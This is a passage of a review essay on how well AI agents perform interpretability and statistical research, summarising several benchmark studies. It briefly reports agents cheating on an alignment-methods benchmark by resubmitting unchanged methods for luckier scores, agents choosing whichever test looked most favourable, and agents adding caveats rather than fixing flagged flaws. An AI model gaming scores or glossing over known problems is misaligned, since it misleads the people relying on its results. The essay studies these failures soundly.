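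### Explaining the parts of a known circuit

Other studies have let agents choose their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain the components of six circuits that people had already described. Two of the circuits perform the name task, and another tracks which object is in which box. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments and revised its explanation, making 14.2 tool calls on average. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activity, or use the "logit lens", which applies the model's final steps to an intermediate state to see which tokens that state makes most likely. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

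The agent did about as well as a one-shot baseline, in which the same model received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. Haklay and colleagues point out that comparing final answers gives no credit for a better research process. But a better process should eventually lead to better answers, and in this study it didn't do so consistently.

The comparison has another problem, which is that Claude already knew some of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the name task without giving it any data, it listed the circuit's heads and their roles. To find out how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

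noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy fell substantially only when α was above 0.7. The agent needed some real data to do well, so it was not just reciting the paper. Its good performance at lower noise levels could have come from memory, but the data might also have been clear enough to show the pattern. If a head always puts 0.9 of its attention on the repeated name, that name still gets about 0.45 when α is 0.5, while the scrambled part falls in random places, so the pattern would remain visible across several prompts.

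In one case the agent's experiments cast doubt on a published explanation. An earlier paper had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent didn't find this pattern consistently. Haklay and colleagues then examined 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is probably far more often than chance, so the label may be incomplete rather than wrong.

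This is good evidence that an agent can choose experiments that expose a weak claim, although the researchers ran the larger test that confirmed the problem. But they also gave the agent the list of components to explain, so it never had to check whether single heads were the right units. Because its patching tool replaced one component's output at a time, it was also unlikely to discover that two heads could substitute for each other.

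*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) reduces the memorisation problem by using 84 small circuits from *InterpBench* and leaving out the name task. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, designs a causal test and decides whether the result supports the proposal. The study tested four models.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
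|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right type of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose overall task the agent described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The scores in the first row are less impressive than they look, because there were only five types of role and one of them covered 72 of the 163 components. An agent that always chose that type would have scored 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best model's descriptions scored only 0.59.

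The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing these proposals, because their plans were incomplete, their code had errors, or they never reached a conclusion. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but barely half of its code ran. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most reliable code. The model that is best at choosing which check to run may therefore not be the best at running it, and a researcher might get better results by using different models for the two jobs.

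The agents again received the circuit in advance. Since the training of *InterpBench* models discourages self-repair, an agent could also do well without considering the locality assumption. The paper adds one case from an ordinary model, a circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of its ten components, and GPT-5.4 explained six. This result is encouraging, but it covers a single circuit whose parts people had already worked out.

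### Searching for features with newer models

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents in September 2026, including agents based on Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent searched an SAE dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represented a concept, such as Portuguese text. The agents wrote their own test sentences and saw which features responded. A good set of sentences would include English ones about Portuguese, to rule out a feature that responds to the topic rather than the language.

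| Measure | Best agent | Expert's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the concept apart from similar texts | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Steering the model's output towards the concept | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |

Both measures run from 0 to 100. For steering, the researchers added the feature's direction to the model's activity, and another model rated how strongly the output expressed the concept. The agents could only measure which texts activated a feature and could not try steering before submitting an answer. Some of the expert features also came from a public set of steering examples, which gave the experts an advantage on the steering measure. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents lag behind in causal validation, but the gap is better evidence that a feature, like many probe directions, can identify a concept well and still be a poor way to change the output.

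The agents could design contrasts that ruled out misleading features, but they often misread the resulting measurements. They also had to submit exactly one feature, so an agent that suspected the concept was spread over several features could not report this.

Agents with better tools could avoid some of these limits. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an agent that probes a model's activity for gender and then steers along the probe's direction to test whether the model uses that direction. This is the right test to add to a probe. But the review reports that current tools for studying a model's internal activity, such as activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activity), have not clearly improved interpretability agents.

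### Choosing a statistical test

None of these studies deliberately gave the agent a problem that violated a method's assumption and counted how often it chose a suitable method. Researchers have done this in data analysis, the closest measured comparison. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduced P-Bench, which has 425 tasks based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives the agent a question and a dataset but no method. The agent has to choose a statistical test, run it, report a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) and say whether the result is significant at the 5% level.

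Some of the datasets contain traps, such as outliers or observations that come in clusters and so aren't independent. The 222 hard tasks have a planted data problem or need a method with demanding assumptions. Miao and colleagues count how often the agent reaches the right decision, and apply a stricter test that also compares its p-value with the one in the answer key. They first convert each p-value to a position on a bell curve:

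z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

Φ⁻¹ gives the value below which a given share of the standard normal distribution falls. The agent passes the stricter test if its decision is right and its z is within 0.5 of the correct one. Suppose the correct p-value is 0.03 and the agent reports 0.001. Both are significant, so the decision is right, but the z values are 2.17 and 3.29. The agent fails the stricter test because they differ by more than 0.5, which means it has greatly overstated the evidence.

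| Model | Easy: right decision | Easy: stricter test | Hard: right decision | Hard: stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B (the Qwen model after special training) | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4 made the right decision on most easy tasks, but on the hard ones it did only slightly better than a coin flip. The stricter test is somewhat harsh because a dataset can have more than one defensible analysis, while the answer key contains only one p-value. Miao and colleagues accept this point, so they didn't reward particular methods in training. The same point is less convincing as a defense of the wrong decisions, though some borderline cases could go either way.

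In one task, GPT-5.4 had to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour was related to the tumour's purity. It identified several outliers but used linear regression anyway, and the outliers produced a highly significant result. A test based on ranks, which reduces the influence of extreme values, found no significant relationship. Better access to the data would not have helped, because GPT-5.4 had already identified the outliers and had the tools to deal with them.

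To train Fisher-R1, Miao and colleagues generated 8,642 simulated tasks with known answers. They first trained the model on worked examples that included a step for checking assumptions, then rewarded it mostly for reporting accurate p-values. Much of the improvement came from completing the analysis. In a smaller version of the model, training cut the number of tasks that failed for operational reasons from 185 to 36 out of 425, while errors in choosing a method fell only from 50 to 29. On tasks with planted data problems, success on the stricter test rose from 12.1% to only 23.1%. None of the trained model's remaining errors was purely a mistake in calculating the p-value.

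### Testing the agent on data with no signal

P-Bench needs an answer key for every task, but the test in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) does not. The researchers gave 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, to GPT-5.2-Codex and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times, with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as meaningless column names or a hint that the answer was yes. It also analysed 100 versions in which the researchers had shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns.

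They then measured how much the two sets of answers overlapped. Suppose the agent leans towards yes in 80% of runs on the real data and 30% of runs on the shuffled data. Taking the smaller share for each answer gives

overlap = min(0.8, 0.3) + min(0.2, 0.7) = 0.5

An overlap of 1 would mean that the agent answered the same way whether or not the data contained a signal. The researchers trusted a positive conclusion only if the average answer was reliably above 50 and the overlap, calculated from the full range of scores, was below 0.2.

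Five datasets passed. Rewolinski and colleagues say that a positive conclusion was not well supported in six others. In one of those six, the agent's average answer was 55.8 but the overlap was 0.28, so the agent leaned towards yes without clearly distinguishing the data from noise. In the other five, its average answer was below 50, so it wasn't usually claiming a positive result. However, someone who runs the agent only once may get an unusual answer. The agent's own confidence is a poor safeguard, because it didn't match how stable the conclusions were. The researchers also saw agents read too much into non-significant estimates and rely on whichever test gave the most favourable result.

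An interpretability researcher could use the same control by shuffling the labels "singular" and "plural" and then asking the agent to find the head that supplies the grammatical number. If the agent still found a convincing head, its report on the correctly labelled data would be weak evidence. Haklay's noise experiment was a version of this test, and the agent's accuracy fell when most of the signal was gone.

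### When a warning doesn't change the plan

Agents also fail to act on warnings in longer projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, and the papers' original authors reviewed the results. The agent completed all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

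The agents had asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. They had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, although they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same problems.

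Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Neither question tested assumption checking, but the failure would matter a great deal there. Suppose an agent finds that later components compensate for most of the effect of removing a head. If it writes that self-repair "may affect the results" but still reports that the head does nothing, the check has not prevented the mistake.

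The same model did much better when people had already set the measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents tried to improve several benchmark scores at once, and a separate program measured the results. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

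The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The benchmarks also depended on human judgement. Methods that agents optimised for a single benchmark didn't generalise, so Chen and colleagues had to know that one benchmark would measure the behaviour poorly. They excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, which included resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, much like repeating an assumption check until it passes.

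One way to make warnings affect conclusions is to let a fixed rule determine what a result means. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a system for testing medical hypotheses that estimates a study's statistical power before the analysis runs. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size if it exists. A non-significant result counts against the hypothesis only if the power is at least 80%, and otherwise a program labels it "underpowered". A non-significant result from a study of 13 patients with 38% power therefore doesn't count against the hypothesis, whatever an agent writes about it.

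Using GPT-5.2 and a smaller model, the system reached the right verdict on 81.4% of the testable hypotheses. The agents didn't see the labels when they wrote those verdicts, so this figure isn't evidence that the rule improved their judgement. The rule's advantage is that the agents can't override it. An interpretability system could likewise label a head "undetermined" when removing it has no effect, unless joint ablations have shown that a backup is unlikely. But someone would have to think of backups before writing that rule.

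### Assumptions nobody has written down

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) points out that the rules of a scientific field are often "implied rather than documented", and that a checker can't apply a rule it doesn't have. A checklist for lesion studies written before Farah named the locality assumption might well have left it out. An agent could have followed that checklist perfectly without questioning the inference that relies on the assumption.

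Their solution is to have agents write scientific arguments as proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Lean rejects a proof if a step needs a premise that the agent hasn't stated. In one task, someone draws ten black balls from a box of 50 and wants to know how likely the next ball is to be black. The agent knows the average share of black balls in similar boxes and how much it varies. A Lean proof has to state that the drawn balls stay out of the box and what shape the distribution of black balls has, both of which an informal answer can easily omit.

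Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each produced accepted proofs for all four tasks in the study. People had to read at most 97 lines of assumptions and conclusions, while the longest proof had 428 lines. The human reviewer had to look at the work more than once in seven of the eight runs.

The same approach could expose the gap in an argument from ablation. The premise "the model fails without H" doesn't imply that H computes the subject's number, so Lean would reject the argument until the agent added a premise about the other components. But Lean would also accept a bad premise, such as "any component whose removal stops a behaviour performs that behaviour". This restates the faulty inference as a premise, and someone would have to notice that.

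Medvedev and colleagues say that approving the assumptions can't be delegated to a machine. They may be right about current agents, but they didn't test whether a second agent could do it. Their tasks were also close to textbook problems, where the missing assumptions are well known. Writing down a familiar assumption when a proof needs it is easier than noticing one that everyone in a field has overlooked.

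In the circuit and SAE studies, the researchers had already decided what the parts were. A direct test of whether interpretability agents check such assumptions would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could take small networks with known mechanisms, add a backup component to some, rotate the axes of others, and leave the rest unchanged. They would then ask an agent to explain each network with a standard method, without mentioning that the method might not fit. They would need the unchanged networks to identify agents that attach the same warning to every report.

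### Arguments for and against automating the checks

Full access makes artificial networks easier to check than brains, for agents as well as people. Most checks are code that produces a number, and another agent or a person can rerun them. People often skip such work because it is slow. In the study by Bai and colleagues, human experts took an average of 2.2 hours to evaluate each piece of research. An agent in the alignment study cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, 2.2 hours of work would cost $330 for a person and about $9 for an agent, not counting the computer that runs the experiments. At that price, even a mediocre checker could be worthwhile if the problems it flagged were easy to verify.

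The shortage of tasks with known answers is a serious obstacle to improving these agents. Fisher-R1's training depended on thousands of such tasks, but interpretability researchers have them mainly for small networks built to have known answers. An agent trained on those networks might learn that each attention head usually performs one function, because that is true of those networks.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If an agent groups two heads as having the same function, a researcher can swap parts of their weights and measure how much the model's predictions change, which should be little if the heads are interchangeable. The team used these changes to score how well each grouping of heads held together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Experts' groups from the published papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28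 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but usually worse than the experts' groups.

Swapping the weights of two heads is a useful way to compare an agent's answers, but it assumes that heads with the same job read from the same directions in the residual stream. Two heads could do the same job while reading from different directions. Swapping their weights would then disrupt the model, and their jobs would wrongly appear to differ.

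*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the broader objection that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor people detect, even without trying to deceive anyone. Overlooked assumptions could easily cause such errors. An agent that has learned from papers that ablate one head at a time may do so too, and a reviewer with the same habit may approve. Running the agent several times would not help much, because every run would probably omit the same check.

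Outsiders also can't easily inspect what agents have done. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. The researchers treat these percentages as rough, though their raters agreed more closely on what had been released than on some other questions. Without a record of the run, a reader can't tell whether an agent tested one attention head or tested 144 and reported the best. None of the systems based on language models had an externally validated check within its research loop.

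These objections are weaker when a person specifies the check, because the person can read the code and repeat the run, than when the agent chooses it. But agents may get better at choosing checks, through either greater general capability or targeted training. Tan and colleagues found that agents' scores on their benchmark rose with the models' general capability, with a rank correlation of 0.80. After targeted training, Fisher-R1, which has only 14 billion parameters, made the right decision on hard statistical tasks more often than GPT-5.4. Nobody has yet measured how well agents notice unstated assumptions in interpretability, so there is no similar trend to extrapolate for that ability.
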